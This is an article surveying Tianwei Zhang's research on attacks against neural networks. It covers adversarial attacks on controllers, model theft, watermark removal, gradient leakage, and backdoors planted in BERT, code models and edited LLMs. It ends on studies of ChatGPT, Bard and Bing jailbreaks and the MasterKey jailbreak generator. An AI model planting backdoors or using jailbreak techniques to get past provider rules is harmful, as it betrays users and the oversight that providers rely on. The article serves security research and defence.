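# Tianwei Zhang's research on backdoors, adversarial attacks and LLM jailbreaks

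## From processor security to attacks on neural networks, 2013–2022

Tianwei Zhang is a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. He studies how someone can fool a trained AI model, copy it, plant hidden behaviour in it or extract private data from it, and how its owner can respond. His group also works on robots, self-driving cars and the scheduling of large computing clusters, and nearly all of this research is joint work.

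Zhang has a bachelor's degree in physics from Peking University and a PhD in electrical engineering from Princeton, which the computer science bibliography DBLP dates to 2017. DBLP also lists many papers he wrote with Ruby Lee, starting in 2012, on the security of processors and cloud servers. He joined NTU in 2019 after two years at Amazon. He is now an associate professor and Provost's Chair in Computing, assistant dean for international engagement in the College of Computing and Data Science, and deputy director of the university's cyber security research centre. On his university page he writes that he does research "mainly for fun" and finds seeing an idea built and validated more rewarding than publishing it. At least four other researchers publish under the same name, so the NTU affiliation is the surest way to identify his papers.

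### A habit from hardware

Customers of a cloud company often share a physical processor and its cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. A spy program can fill the cache, wait, and time how long it takes to read its own data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache another customer has used. The program can use enough of these timings to work out a secret such as an encryption key, without ever reading the other customer's memory.

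In his early papers on this problem, Zhang defines what an attacker can reach, measures what leaks, and then builds a defence. In 2013 he and his co-authors examined metrics for side-channel vulnerability, and in 2014 he and Lee modelled how much information different cache designs leak. CloudRadar, a detection system, followed in 2016, and CloudShelter, which protects a virtual machine's share of memory, in 2017. Zhang does not present this order as a doctrine, but the best of his later work on neural networks follows it closely. In 2018 he, Yinqian Zhang and Lee combined the two subjects by using neural networks to analyse cache side channels.

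The vocabulary of the field takes some learning. These are the terms that matter most.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can reach and wants | A thief can watch a robot move but cannot open its software |
| Black-box access | The attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internals | A member of the public types into a chatbot |
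| Adversarial example | An input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong | A few stickers make a car's camera misread a stop sign |
| Backdoor | A hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger | A face scanner admits anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses |
| Trigger | The word, pattern or feature that activates a backdoor | The glasses |
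| Attack success rate | The share of attempts in which an attack gets the result the attacker wants, as each study defines it | 90 misread signs in 100 attempts make 90% |
| Pre-trained model | A model that its maker trains once on broad data and others adapt to their own tasks | A hospital tunes a general text model to sort its letters |
| Model extraction | Copying a model's behaviour or design without permission | A rival trains its own translator on a paid service's answers |
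| Watermark | A hidden, testable mark that shows who owns a model or where an output came from | Only the owner's model gives agreed wrong labels to a secret set of pictures |
| Side channel | Information that leaks from how a computer runs, such as timing or memory use, and not from its output | A password check takes longer when more letters are right |
| Large language model (LLM) | A model that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue or answer text | The model behind ChatGPT |
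| Jailbreak | A prompt that gets a chatbot to answer what its provider's rules forbid | A role-play request draws out an answer the chatbot would normally refuse |
| Prompt injection | Text that makes an application's language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's | A hidden line on a web page changes what a summarising tool reports |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | Letting a model look up documents and use them in its answer | A helpdesk bot searches the manual before it replies |
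| Red-teaming | Attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do | Staff spend a week trying to get banned pictures out of their own image generator |
| Agent | A language model that uses tools and takes actions over many steps | A program reads a bug report, edits the code and runs the tests |

### Disturbing a controller at the right moment

By 2020 researchers knew much more about fooling image classifiers than about fooling systems that choose actions. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller observes its surroundings, picks an action, receives a reward, and learns which actions earn rewards. (Researchers also call this controller an agent, in an older sense than the one in the table.) The first attacks altered what the controller saw at every step, and a more selective attack still had to alter about a quarter of the steps, which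 is easy to notice. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked how few steps an attacker has to disturb.

In their "critical point" attack, the attacker first records the environment and trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker simulates the wrong actions it could force over the next N steps, predicts the state M steps ahead, and compares it with the state the controller would have reached undisturbed. It measures the damage as |T(s′) − T(s)|, where T scores how close a state is to disaster. The attacker attacks if the damage exceeds a set threshold, and otherwise waits one step and calculates again. For a simulated racing car, T was the distance from the middle of the road, and the attacker judged a single false steering command by its predicted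 effect at the third step.

One limitation is that someone has to write T by hand for each task. The "antagonist" attack avoids this by training a second controller whose reward is the negative of the victim's. This controller learns when to interfere and which wrong action to force. Both versions then use a standard technique for adversarial examples to compute the small change to the input that produces the chosen action.

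Disturbing one step was enough to make the racing car crash or lose control, while the best earlier method needed to disturb about 80 steps of a 400-step drive. In the video games Pong and Breakout, the critical point attack needed 2 steps, compared with 6 in Pong and 5 in Breakout for the earlier method. The antagonist attack needed 3 steps in each game and between 1 and 5 in four simulated robot tasks. The earlier method did worse on the racetrack because it struck when the controller most strongly preferred one action, which happened on the straight, where a mistake does little harm. The new attack struck near the corner.

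These counts measure the attack's stealth but are a poor measure of the effort it requires. The prediction model learned from about 20 million frames from the victim's own training, and the attacker uses the victim's policy to predict its moves. Someone attacking a car on a real road would normally have access to neither the training frames nor the policy.

In 2021 Zhang, Han Qiu of Tsinghua University and others published a paper in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* on adversarial attacks against network intrusion detection for connected devices. These detectors raise an alarm when network traffic looks hostile, so an adversarial example is a hostile message that passes for a harmless one. The attacker has less freedom to alter traffic than to alter an image, because many bytes in a network packet have fixed meanings and the disguised attack still has to work when it arrives.

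### Cleaning the input

Qiu and Zhang also worked on defences. DBLP lists several of their papers from 2020 and 2021, including FenceBox, a platform for defending against adversarial examples with data augmentation (the shifts, crops and colour changes that engineers apply to training pictures). The defence changes the input before it reaches the model.

The defence can work because the attacker's calculation holds only for particular pixels at particular positions and values. For each pixel, the attacker calculates which direction of change moves the model's answer towards the wrong label, then shifts the pixel slightly that way. Thousands of these shifts together change the answer, though one alone would not. Suppose the attacker has moved each pixel by 2 brightness levels out of 256, and the defence rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 16. Most pixels then end up with the same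 value as they would have without the attack. If the defence also moves or rescales the picture, the remaining changes meet different weights inside the network and largely cancel out. The object in the photograph is large enough that the model can still recognise it.

All of this assumes that the attacker targets the model alone. An attacker who knows the transformation can treat it and the model as one system and search for a perturbation that still works after the rounding or the shift. A gradient measures how the output changes when the input changes slightly. Rounding leaves no usable gradient because a slight change usually has no effect, so the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation. If the defence chooses its transformation at random, the attacker averages over many draws. Such an attack takes more computation and may need a more visible perturbation, but the defence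 does not rule it out. One of the 2020 papers has "more advanced gradient obfuscation" in its title. Such obfuscation is a weakness because it stops attackers who depend on the gradient but does not remove the model's vulnerabilities.

The group later used the same kind of transformation to defend against backdoors, in a framework called DeepSweep, and to erase watermarks.

### Stealing a model and proving whose it is

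A company that sells a trained controller usually ships it as a closed product. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, including Zhang, 2020) presented the first extraction attack on such controllers. In the threat model, the attacker can run the product in its normal surroundings and watch what it does in each situation, but knows nothing about its design or training and cannot see how confident it is in a choice.

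The theft has two stages. First, the thief works out which family of training algorithm produced the target, which is possible because controllers from different families behave differently even on the same task. Chen and colleagues trained 50 controllers for each of five algorithm families, recorded 50 sequences of actions from each, and trained a classifier on the recordings. In the simpler of two test environments, a pole balanced on a cart, the classifier identified the right family 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 54% for one family to 99% for another.

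The second stage is imitation learning. A copy generates behaviour while a second network is trained to distinguish it from the original's, and the two train against each other until the difference is small. With the right family, the copy could match the original's score, and for one algorithm its choices were nearly indistinguishable from the original's in 97% of situations. The copy never caught up in a run with the wrong family, so the first stage matters.

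The 82.4% figure probably overstates the classifier's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers split their recordings at random into training and test sets, so recordings of the same controller could land in both. In a more telling trial on new targets with altered settings, accuracy stayed around 80% when the learning rate or training length changed, and fell to 71.6%, still far above chance, when the target had an extra layer. However, Chen and colleagues demonstrated the copying itself only on the cart and pole, and they concede that a target built from several models together would defeat the classifier.

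The watermark test should worry owners most. A controller's watermark was usually a set of strange situations that never occur in normal use, each with a prescribed response. Chen and colleagues marked controllers this way and copied them. The copies scored as well as the originals in normal use but failed the ownership check, because a thief only observes ordinary behaviour and so never learns the secret responses. The three counter-measures they suggest remained untested: detecting an imitator's query pattern, adding randomness to the controller's behaviour, and keeping the training algorithm secret.

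If a copy inherits only a model's ordinary behaviour, a watermark must be part of that behaviour to survive copying. In 2021 the same group, with Chen again as first author, published "Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models", which places the mark in sequences of decisions over time. A 2022 paper by Yutong Wu, Qiu, Zhang and others dealt with encoders. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to turn pictures into lists of numbers that are similar for two altered versions of one picture and different for different pictures. Because the encoder produces no label, the owner cannot simply arrange for a secret wrong one. The customer will also build something else on top of the encoder before anyone checks for theft.

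Thieves can also copy a neural network's design instead of its behaviour, and Zhang's work on this draws directly on his training in hardware. Each type of layer makes the processor perform its own pattern of calculations and memory accesses, and a spy on the same machine can infer parts of that pattern from timing. NASPY, which Xiaoxuan Lou, Zhang and others published in 2022, automates the recovery of designs produced by automated search. In the same year, Lou, Zhang and two colleagues published a method that uses the same kind of leak, through cache side channels, to verify ownership of an architecture by checking a suspect machine for it.

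The group's own contribution to watermark removal sits awkwardly beside all this. Many watermarks for image classifiers are backdoors put to honest use: the owner trains the model to give prescribed answers to a secret set of pictures and later demands those answers as proof. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018)

 tested such marks against fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data, even by a thief with as much data as the owner, and reported that the original mark survived. *REFIT* (2019) then showed that fine-tuning does remove watermarks if the thief schedules the learning rate carefully.

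In *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead targeted the secret pictures that owners use to test for watermarks. Their attack adds an imperceptible pattern to every incoming picture and distorts it spatially, so that the model no longer recognises the owner's test pictures. The attacker then lightly fine-tunes the model so that it can handle ordinary pictures altered in the same way. The thief does not need to know what the mark looks like. Guo and colleagues report "very high success rates" against the leading schemes of the time and propose ways to strengthen watermarks. A later watermarking paper, *Free Fine-tuning* (2022), treats this class of attack as the biggest threat to watermarks, because it needs no training data for the input step and works regardless of the scheme. An owner's secret picture and an attacker's adversarial example both depend on fine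 detail that the model processes in a particular way, so a filter that disrupts one is likely to disrupt the other.

### What shared gradients give away

In federated learning several parties, hospitals for instance, train one model together without pooling their records. Each party computes a gradient on its own data, in effect a list of small corrections that would make the model fit that data better, and shares only the gradient. But the gradient depends on the data. Someone who receives it can start from a random picture x′ with a guessed label y′, compute the gradient that this pair would have produced, and keep adjusting the pair to reduce the mismatch

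‖∇W(x, y) − ∇W(x′, y′)‖

where x and y are the private picture and its label. When the two gradients nearly agree, x′ can look very much like x.

*Privacy-preserving Collaborative Learning with Automatic Transformation Search* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2020), with Zhang as corresponding author, applied the group's transformations to this problem. Each participant transforms its pictures before computing gradients and never trains on the originals. Choosing the transformations is difficult because most random combinations give poor protection and some ruin the model.

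They first devised a score for how much the gradients reveal about a private picture. It is calculated by moving in a straight line from a random picture to the private one and recording how similar the gradient at each step is to the private picture's gradient. If the similarity climbs steadily, an attacker can use it to work toward the private picture, but if it stays flat almost to the end, it gives the attacker no guidance. The privacy score is the area under this curve, and a smaller area means better privacy. Over 100 trial combinations of image transformations, the score correlated at 0.697 with the quality of the pictures that a real attack recovered, which is decent for a shortcut but leaves plenty of room for error. A second score estimates the effect on accuracy without training a full model. They used both scores to assess a sample of 1,500 of the 127,550 possible combinations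 of up to three transformations from a library of 50, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. Sideways shifts and changes in brightness and contrast proved the most useful.

On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, the fidelity of the recovered pictures fell from 13.88 to 7.64 decibels, while the model's accuracy rose slightly, from 76.88% to 77.92%. Adding random noise to the gradients instead did much worse. One setting left fidelity at 11.44 decibels and cut accuracy to 48.2%. The claim of negligible loss of accuracy holds less well on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where accuracy on the same type of network dropped from 95.03% to 92.23%.

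Gao and colleagues tested six attacks, all existing techniques or variants of them, and left attacks designed to get around the defence to future work. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues at ETH Zurich did that work within a year. In *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2021), they derived the best possible attack for someone who knows how the data and the defended gradients are distributed, and showed that earlier attacks approximate it. They then built a tailored attack for each of three recent defences, including the transformation search, and all three defences failed early in training. Early failure matters because participants send gradients from the first round, and a picture leaked then stays leaked even if the defence works well on the finished model. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) reported further attacks on the two defences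 other than the transformation search, and on one based on added noise.

The group's own survey, *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (2021), classifies the transformation search as a method whose privacy claims rest on experiments rather than a theoretical guarantee. The Zurich result supports that classification. The method takes little compute and makes attacks harder for an attacker who does not adapt.

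How much protection is needed depends on the server that collects the gradients. Gao and colleagues assumed a server that follows the rules and only looks at what it receives. For that case, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) found that reconstructing pictures by this kind of matching appears improbable on modern, performance-tuned image models, even when a gradient comes from a single picture. *ARES* (Gong, Leo Yu Zhang of Griffith University, and colleagues, 2026) considered a dishonest server that alters the model's weights, but not its architecture, before sending the model out. The attack recovered individual training samples from large batches and stayed effective against five kinds of defence, including data augmentation, the family to which the transformation search belongs. Tianwei Zhang co-wrote a 2025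 paper on strengthening gradient leakage by poisoning the model.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how the attacks have also spread from images to language models, where gradients may expose sensitive text. Shifts and contrast changes have no direct equivalent in text, so Gao and colleagues suggested deleting, shuffling or replacing words. They left the search for good combinations to later work.

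## Backdoors in shared and pre-trained models, 2021–2025

Most developers who need a model start with something made by others. They download a pre-trained model from a public site such as Hugging Face and fine-tune it on their own data, or they buy a dataset, pay contractors to label one, or rent a cloud service that does the training. Any of these suppliers could plant a backdoor, and the developer's tests will rarely reveal it because the developer does not know the trigger.

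Shared models pose a supply-chain problem that software companies have long faced. One tampered component reaches everyone who builds on it, and the attacker does not need to know who they are. A programmer can read the source code of a suspicious library, but nobody can read the millions or billions of numbers in a neural network's weights in that way. Zhang and his co-authors have studied attackers who train the whole model, supply only the labels, or alter only the finished weights.

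### Poisoning the pre-training

Earlier backdoors in language models were built for one task, so the attacker had to guess how the victim would use the model. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) removed that requirement in *BadPre*. Their attacker publishes a general language model and has no control over it afterwards. They used Google's BERT, which learns by filling in words hidden in a sentence. The attacker continues this training on a mixture of normal text and text containing rare trigger words, and gives random words as the right answers whenever a trigger is present. The model learns to form a wrong internal representation of any sentence with a trigger. Users later adapt the model on clean text, where the triggers almost never occur, so the new training does not correct the fault.

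Chen and colleagues adapted the poisoned BERT to ten tasks, from judging film reviews to finding names in news text. On clean inputs, scores changed by about 1% or less on eight tasks, but fell by about 4% on question answering and by 7.7% on one test of textual inference. When the input contained a trigger, accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.2% to 51.3%, about chance level, and the score for finding names fell from 88.0 to 40.9. Question answering scores fell least, by 19% to 29%. These figures measure lost performance rather than attack success rates, because the attacker does not aim for any particular wrong answer.

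*UOR* (2023) objects on this ground that BadPre mainly disrupts the model, whereas a backdoor should produce a label that the attacker has chosen. The difference matters to someone who wants a spam filter to pass one message, because that requires a particular wrong answer. On tasks with two possible answers, though, the difference may be small. In a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, one of Chen and colleagues' scores fell from about 87 to zero, which happens only when a model recognises none of the genuine matches. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes an attacker who tries the known triggers on the adapted model until one of them always gives the answer he wants. He cannot be sure in advance that any of them will.

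Chen and colleagues also tested a defence called ONION, which removes each word in turn and uses a second language model to check whether the sentence becomes more natural. It caught single triggers so reliably that accuracy returned to normal, but most poisoned inputs with two triggers got through because removing either one still left an odd sentence.

In *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) presented a backdoor attack that lets the attacker choose among several outcomes. They poisoned PLBART and CodeT5, two models that developers adapt to find bugs, translate between programming languages or write functions from a description. Their triggers are statements that have no effect when the program runs, so that the program still works. For classification tasks, the attack ties each trigger to its own fixed internal representation, which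 leads to a particular label after adaptation. For tasks that produce code, a trigger makes the model insert a faulty line, delete a line or reverse an operator, such as changing "equal" to "not equal".

Attack success rates on the two classification tasks were between 98% and 100%. On code generation, they depended heavily on how success was defined. The models inserted the faulty line in 64% to 99.8% of attempts and changed the operator in 13% to 67%. When the rest of the function also had to be correct, success rates ranged from below 4% to 61.3%. Much of this gap comes from the models' weakness at the task, since even the clean versions exactly repaired only about 7% of the longer buggy functions. The larger CodeT5 was generally easier to exploit than PLBART, so better code models may well make the attack more dangerous. No score on clean inputs fell by much more than one point.

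Li and colleagues tried two defences, and neither was satisfactory. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, lowered most success rates, but the attack still worked. Resetting the final layers before fine-tuning stopped nearly all the insertions and operator changes but did little against deletions, and it lowered accuracy in translating between Java and C# by about ten points. The classification backdoor fails if the user makes the model write out its label as text.

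Li and colleagues advise developers to download from trusted platforms and check a model's output before using it, and they want platforms to publish weights with digital signatures. A signature shows who published a model and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not protect developers when the publisher is the attacker, which is the case they studied.

### False labels on genuine pictures

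A company that collects its own photographs avoids some of these risks, but it may still pay outsiders to label them. In 2023 Kangjie Chen, Xiaoxuan Lou, Zhang and two colleagues published an attack for this situation. It targets multi-label models, which list all the objects they detect in a picture. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) explains that the attacker chooses a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, and falsifies the labels of training pictures that contain all of them, so that the combination becomes the trigger. A model could learn, for example, that such a scene contains no pedestrian.

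Inspecting the pictures alone cannot reveal the attack, because they are all unaltered photographs of ordinary streets and only the labels are wrong. The company has to compare the labels with the pictures, perhaps by having a second labeller label some of them again. Even then, a small random sample may miss the problem, since the false labels all belong to one kind of scene.

This stealthy method gives the attacker less control. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, he cannot add the trigger to a picture of his choice and must rely on pictures that already contain the right objects.

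### Editing the finished weights

An attacker with no access to the training can download a clean model, alter it and upload the result as a new one. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, did this with model editing, a technique for changing single facts in a language model without retraining it. The technique treats some layers as a store of associations. A layer's weight matrix W turns a key, such as the representation of "the capital of France", into a value that leads the model to say "Paris". An editor looks for a small change Δ to the weights that gives the key a new value. In a backdoor, the key represents the trigger and the value leads to the attacker's answer. The ideal change makes this sum as small as possible:

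‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)K_b − V_b‖

K and V are the keys and values already in the model, and K_b and V_b are the backdoor's. The first term preserves normal behaviour and the second installs the backdoor. One example is enough for a fact, but a trigger's representation varies with the sentence around it, so Li and colleagues used 15 examples, each with and without the trigger.

The edit took 120 seconds on GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 380 seconds on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Conventional poisoning of GPT2-XL took more than two hours and 67,349 examples. It also lowered the score on an unrelated question-answering test from 44.5 to 31.6, while the edit lowered it only to 44.3. Across four tasks, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time without further training of the model, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point.

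Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data, the obvious defence, did little to remove the backdoor. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the full training sets of two tasks, the trigger still worked almost every time on GPT2-XL and 85% to 89% of the time on GPT-J. Tools that scan training data for poison do not apply here, because they have no data to scan. Changing the wording of the user's task weakened the attack more, with success falling from 100% to about 60% when the model had to call a film review "bad" instead of "negative".

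The largest model they attacked was Llama-2-13B, with success rates between 96% and 99%. Larger models needed more examples to reach a given rate. The tasks were also simple, with short answers, and the triggers were single words or short phrases, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026 and the long tasks people give them. Users can detect an edited model passed off as the original by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the original developer published. This does not work if the attacker offers the edited model as a new product, as in this threat model.

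### Repairing a suspect model

*DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence for owners who suspect that their image classifier has a backdoor. The owner first fine-tunes the model on distorted clean pictures to weaken the backdoor, then distorts every incoming picture before the model classifies it to disrupt the trigger. The group's defences against adversarial examples also distort incoming pictures.

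To choose the distortions, Qiu and colleagues tested 71 of them on three attacks, whose triggers were a watermark across the whole picture, a small pattern in one corner and an invisible perturbation. They discarded any that left accuracy at 70% or less on any of the three models, and kept the six that weakened the triggers most. These were a lens-like distortion, three median filters, which smooth a picture by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and two random combinations of shifting and rescaling. The owner fine-tunes the model for five passes over 10,000 clean pictures altered with all six. For incoming pictures, the researchers searched the possible subsets and selected two of the median filters and one of the random transformations. They then tested the resulting defence on five attacks they had not used in the search.

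Both stages are needed. Applying all six transformations to incoming pictures without fine-tuning cut accuracy at recognising celebrities from 96% to 40%, and the watermark trigger still worked 36% of the time. With both stages, accuracy was 91% and the trigger worked 1% of the time. With fine-tuning alone, a small square trigger could still work every time on the same celebrity pictures.

Qiu and colleagues scored each defence by its accuracy on clean pictures and its attack success rate on pictures with triggers. These are the averages over all eight attacks.

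| Defence | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 95.4% |
| DeepSweep | 83.1% | 5.3% |
| Neural Cleanse (finds the target label, then retrains) | 89.1% | 38.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 84.1% | 54.7% |
| Fine-pruning, then fine-tuning | 88.2% | 64.2% |
| FLIP (transforms the input only) | 82.8% | 41.7% |
| ShrinkPad-4 (transforms the input only) | 83.7% | 50.2% |

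The table slightly understates Neural Cleanse's performance. Neural Cleanse could not handle three of the eight attacks, and its averages match the result of counting those three as undefended. On the other five, it had an average attack success rate of 9.3% and kept 89.1% accuracy, compared with 2.9% and 85.0% for DeepSweep. An owner who expects only simple triggers might reasonably prefer Neural Cleanse. Each rate is also based on only 200 pictures. The requirement for 10,000 clean pictures is demanding, since the celebrity dataset has only 11,070 training pictures and an owner with that many clean ones would have nearly enough to train a new model.

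Qiu and colleagues did not design DeepSweep for triggers that are real objects, such as special glasses or a car of a certain colour. Distortions mild enough to keep the objects in a picture recognisable will usually preserve such a trigger too, so DeepSweep should also fail against the clean-image attack. It does not cover text either, though they suggest deleting or shuffling words. They did not test an attacker who knows the defence, arguing that its random transformations would make it difficult to attack. That argument needs a test, because a tailored attack defeated the transformations the group used against gradient leakage.

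### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can tamper with even a clean model after its owner has installed it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows. On a shared machine, like the cloud servers in Zhang's early work, one customer's program may be able to alter another customer's model this way. Changing a few bits can be enough, because flipping the leading bit of a weight changes its value greatly.

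*Aegis* (Wang et al., 2023), co-authored by Tianwei Zhang, is a defence against targeted bit-flip attacks, which leave the model working normally except on chosen inputs. The paper covers two attacks that install a backdoor with a trigger and one that makes the model misclassify a single chosen image. Each flip takes tens or hundreds of seconds, so a good defence forces the attacker to make more of them. Earlier defences restricted every weight to two values, which protects against attacks that simply wreck the model but can make targeted ones easier. In one comparison, this restriction reduced the number of flips an attacker needed from 206 to 50.

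The targeted attacks choose bits for their effect on the model's final output. Aegis lets the model answer from its hidden layers instead. The owner attaches a small classifier to each hidden layer and trains these classifiers without changing the original weights. For every picture, Aegis selects a few classifiers at random, usually three to five, and takes the first answer whose confidence passes a threshold, or the answer of the last selected classifier if none passes. Flipped bits in layers after the classifier it uses have no effect on the answer.

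A flipped bit in an earlier layer can still do harm, so Aegis adds a second protection. The owner copies the model and, in the copy, flips the bits whose gradients suggest they matter most. The owner then trains the small classifiers on the outputs of both the intact model and the damaged copy, so that they learn to give the right answer from either.

Wang and colleagues tested two image networks on four datasets and allowed the attacker 50 bit flips. The attacks succeeded 52% to 100% of the time without a defence and 0.3% to 36% of the time with Aegis, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. In a demonstration on real memory, ten flips had a success rate of 77.8% on an unprotected network and 2.0% on a protected one. Aegis also roughly halved the average running time on two small devices, because many images are classified before they reach the network's final layer.

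An attacker who knows about Aegis can choose bits that affect all the exits at once, which raises success rates considerably, to between 10% and 61%. The five- to tenfold reduction reported in the paper's abstract therefore does not apply to this kind of attacker. Wang and colleagues say that they aim to make attacks harder and that enough bit flips could still defeat the defence.

An outside test raises doubts about the special training. In *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, a coursework project at the University of Toronto, Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024) replaced it with ordinary data augmentation, such as rotated and blurred pictures. On handwritten digits, this lowered the attack success rate for all four networks by between 0.7 and 10.9 points. However, the exits were no longer evenly spread. The early classifiers were often confident enough to answer on such easy pictures, so an attacker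 who knew about the defence could target them. The evidence is modest, since several of the rates were already close to the 10% expected by chance with ten digits, and the study did not test such an attacker. Both studies used small image networks, and there appears to be no public test of Aegis on a current large language model.

Aegis was not designed to stop attacks that only ruin a model's accuracy, although in a side test it at least doubled the number of bit flips they needed. It also does not remove a backdoor that was already in the model when the owner received it. *One-bit Flip Is All You Need*, which Jianshuo Dong, Han Qiu, Zhang and others published in 2023, describes an attack that combines tampering during training with bit flips afterward. The attacker takes part in training and releases a model that behaves normally but needs only about one flip on average to turn malicious,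 so the number of flips required is a poor measure of the owner's safety.

### Backdoors that wait for a conversion

More recent work deals with backdoors that stay inactive until the user processes the model. Many users quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. An attacker can set the weights so that the trigger does nothing in the original file but works after quantization rounds them. Someone who scans the download will find a model that behaves normally. In 2024 Boheng Li, Zhang and others published a way to remove these backdoors by correcting the outputs of the quantized model's layers.

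ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists two more papers on backdoor attacks that Zhang co-wrote in 2025. *Taught Well Learned Ill* concerns backdoors that depend on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. In the other paper, on a federated learning method called Scaffold, honest participants may become accomplices in a backdoor attack. A clean test of the original model may not hold after quantization or distillation, so the owner has to test the version that will run.

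Like BadPre, *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2025), by Hao Wang, Shangwei Guo, Zhang and others, describes a backdoor that passes from a pre-trained model to whatever users build on it. The attack alters embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent its inputs. It gives an input with a trigger an embedding almost indistinguishable from that of a reference input the attacker has chosen, so a model built on top will tend to treat the two inputs alike.

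## Jailbreaks and prompt injection in deployed chatbots, 2023–2026

An attacker needs access to a model's training data, labels or weights to plant a backdoor, but can jailbreak a chatbot just by sending it prompts. Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, users were publicly sharing prompts online that got past OpenAI's rules. Zhang and his colleagues tested these prompts in the spring of 2023, then moved on to other companies' chatbots and to commercial products built on language models. Yi Liu and Gelei Deng, both PhD students at NTU at the time, are first authors on most of these papers.

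### Sorting the public jailbreaks

For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues collected 78 jailbreak prompts from one of these websites. Three of them sorted the prompts independently, then agreed on ten patterns, which they grouped into three types. Pretending prompts (97% of the collection) place the forbidden question inside a fiction, such as a role-play. Privilege escalation prompts (18%) try to persuade the model that its restrictions no longer apply. Attention shifting prompts (6%) change the task, for instance from answering a question to translating a text. Many prompts combined types. Liu and colleagues think pretending is so common because it takes little technical knowledge.

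They then wrote five questions on each of eight topics that OpenAI's policy prohibited. They put each question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 five times with every prompt and judged the answers by hand. The 31,200 queries cost about $402.

GPT-3.5 gave a forbidden answer in 87.2% of jailbreak attempts and GPT-4 in 74.6%. (The paper's text once gives 87.2% for GPT-4, but its tables show that this is GPT-3.5's rate.) Both averages include two topics, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, on which the models answered every time, GPT-4 even without a jailbreak. On the other six topics, the rates were 82.9% for GPT-3.5 and 66.1% for GPT-4. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered only 8 of 150 questions on those six topics, or 5.3%.

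Protection also varied among the topics on which OpenAI did enforce its restrictions. Jailbreaks worked on GPT-4 in 45.2% of attempts to get harmful content, such as advice on cyberbullying, and in 76.5% of attempts to get help with fraud. Liu and colleagues compared these differences with the penalties in American law and found no close match, though they say they are not legal experts.

The ranking of the ten patterns is weaker evidence, because the best and worst patterns were each used in only two of the 78 prompts. Prompts that simulate a jailbreak worked 93.5% of the time, and prompts that ask the model to run a program worked 69.0% of the time. The well-known "Do Anything Now" prompts are more informative. An older version worked in 93 of 200 attempts, and a version that appeared nine days later worked in all 200. OpenAI had started to block the older wording, and users had rewritten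 it. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest retraining the model to recognise how jailbreak prompts lead to prohibited answers, with separate checks on the prompt and on the output.

### MasterKey

In *MASTERKEY*, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2024, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. For a baseline, they used 85 existing jailbreak prompts and 20 questions on four topics that every provider prohibited: illegal activity, harmful content, privacy violations and adult content. They tried each prompt with each question ten times on each of four chatbots, for a total of 68,000 queries. The prompts succeeded 21.12% of the time on GPT-3.5, 7.13% on GPT-4, 0.40% on Bard and 0.63% on Bing Chat.

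The OpenAI figures are far below those of the earlier study, in which jailbreaks on the same four topics worked 82.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 63.6% on GPT-4. Deng and colleagues took prompts from the same website and from the earlier paper, and they note that many no longer worked on newer versions. The studies' different questions may explain part of the gap, but OpenAI had probably also patched many jailbreaks in the months between them.

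The team inferred from outside how the hidden filters of Bard and Bing Chat behaved, an approach that recalls Zhang's side-channel research. They also trained a language model, MasterKey, to write new jailbreaks, and compared it with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna, the open model they had built it from. Each of the four models rewrote the 85 prompts in ten ways, and the team tried every version with all 20 questions on all four chatbots, a total of 272,000 queries.

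The paper's abstract reports an average success rate of 21.58% for MasterKey, compared with 7.33% for the original prompts. A breakdown by chatbot makes the average easier to judge. These figures are averages across the four topics.

| Chatbot under attack | Original prompts | Prompts rewritten by GPT-4 | MasterKey's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1% | 32.7% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4 | 7.2% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
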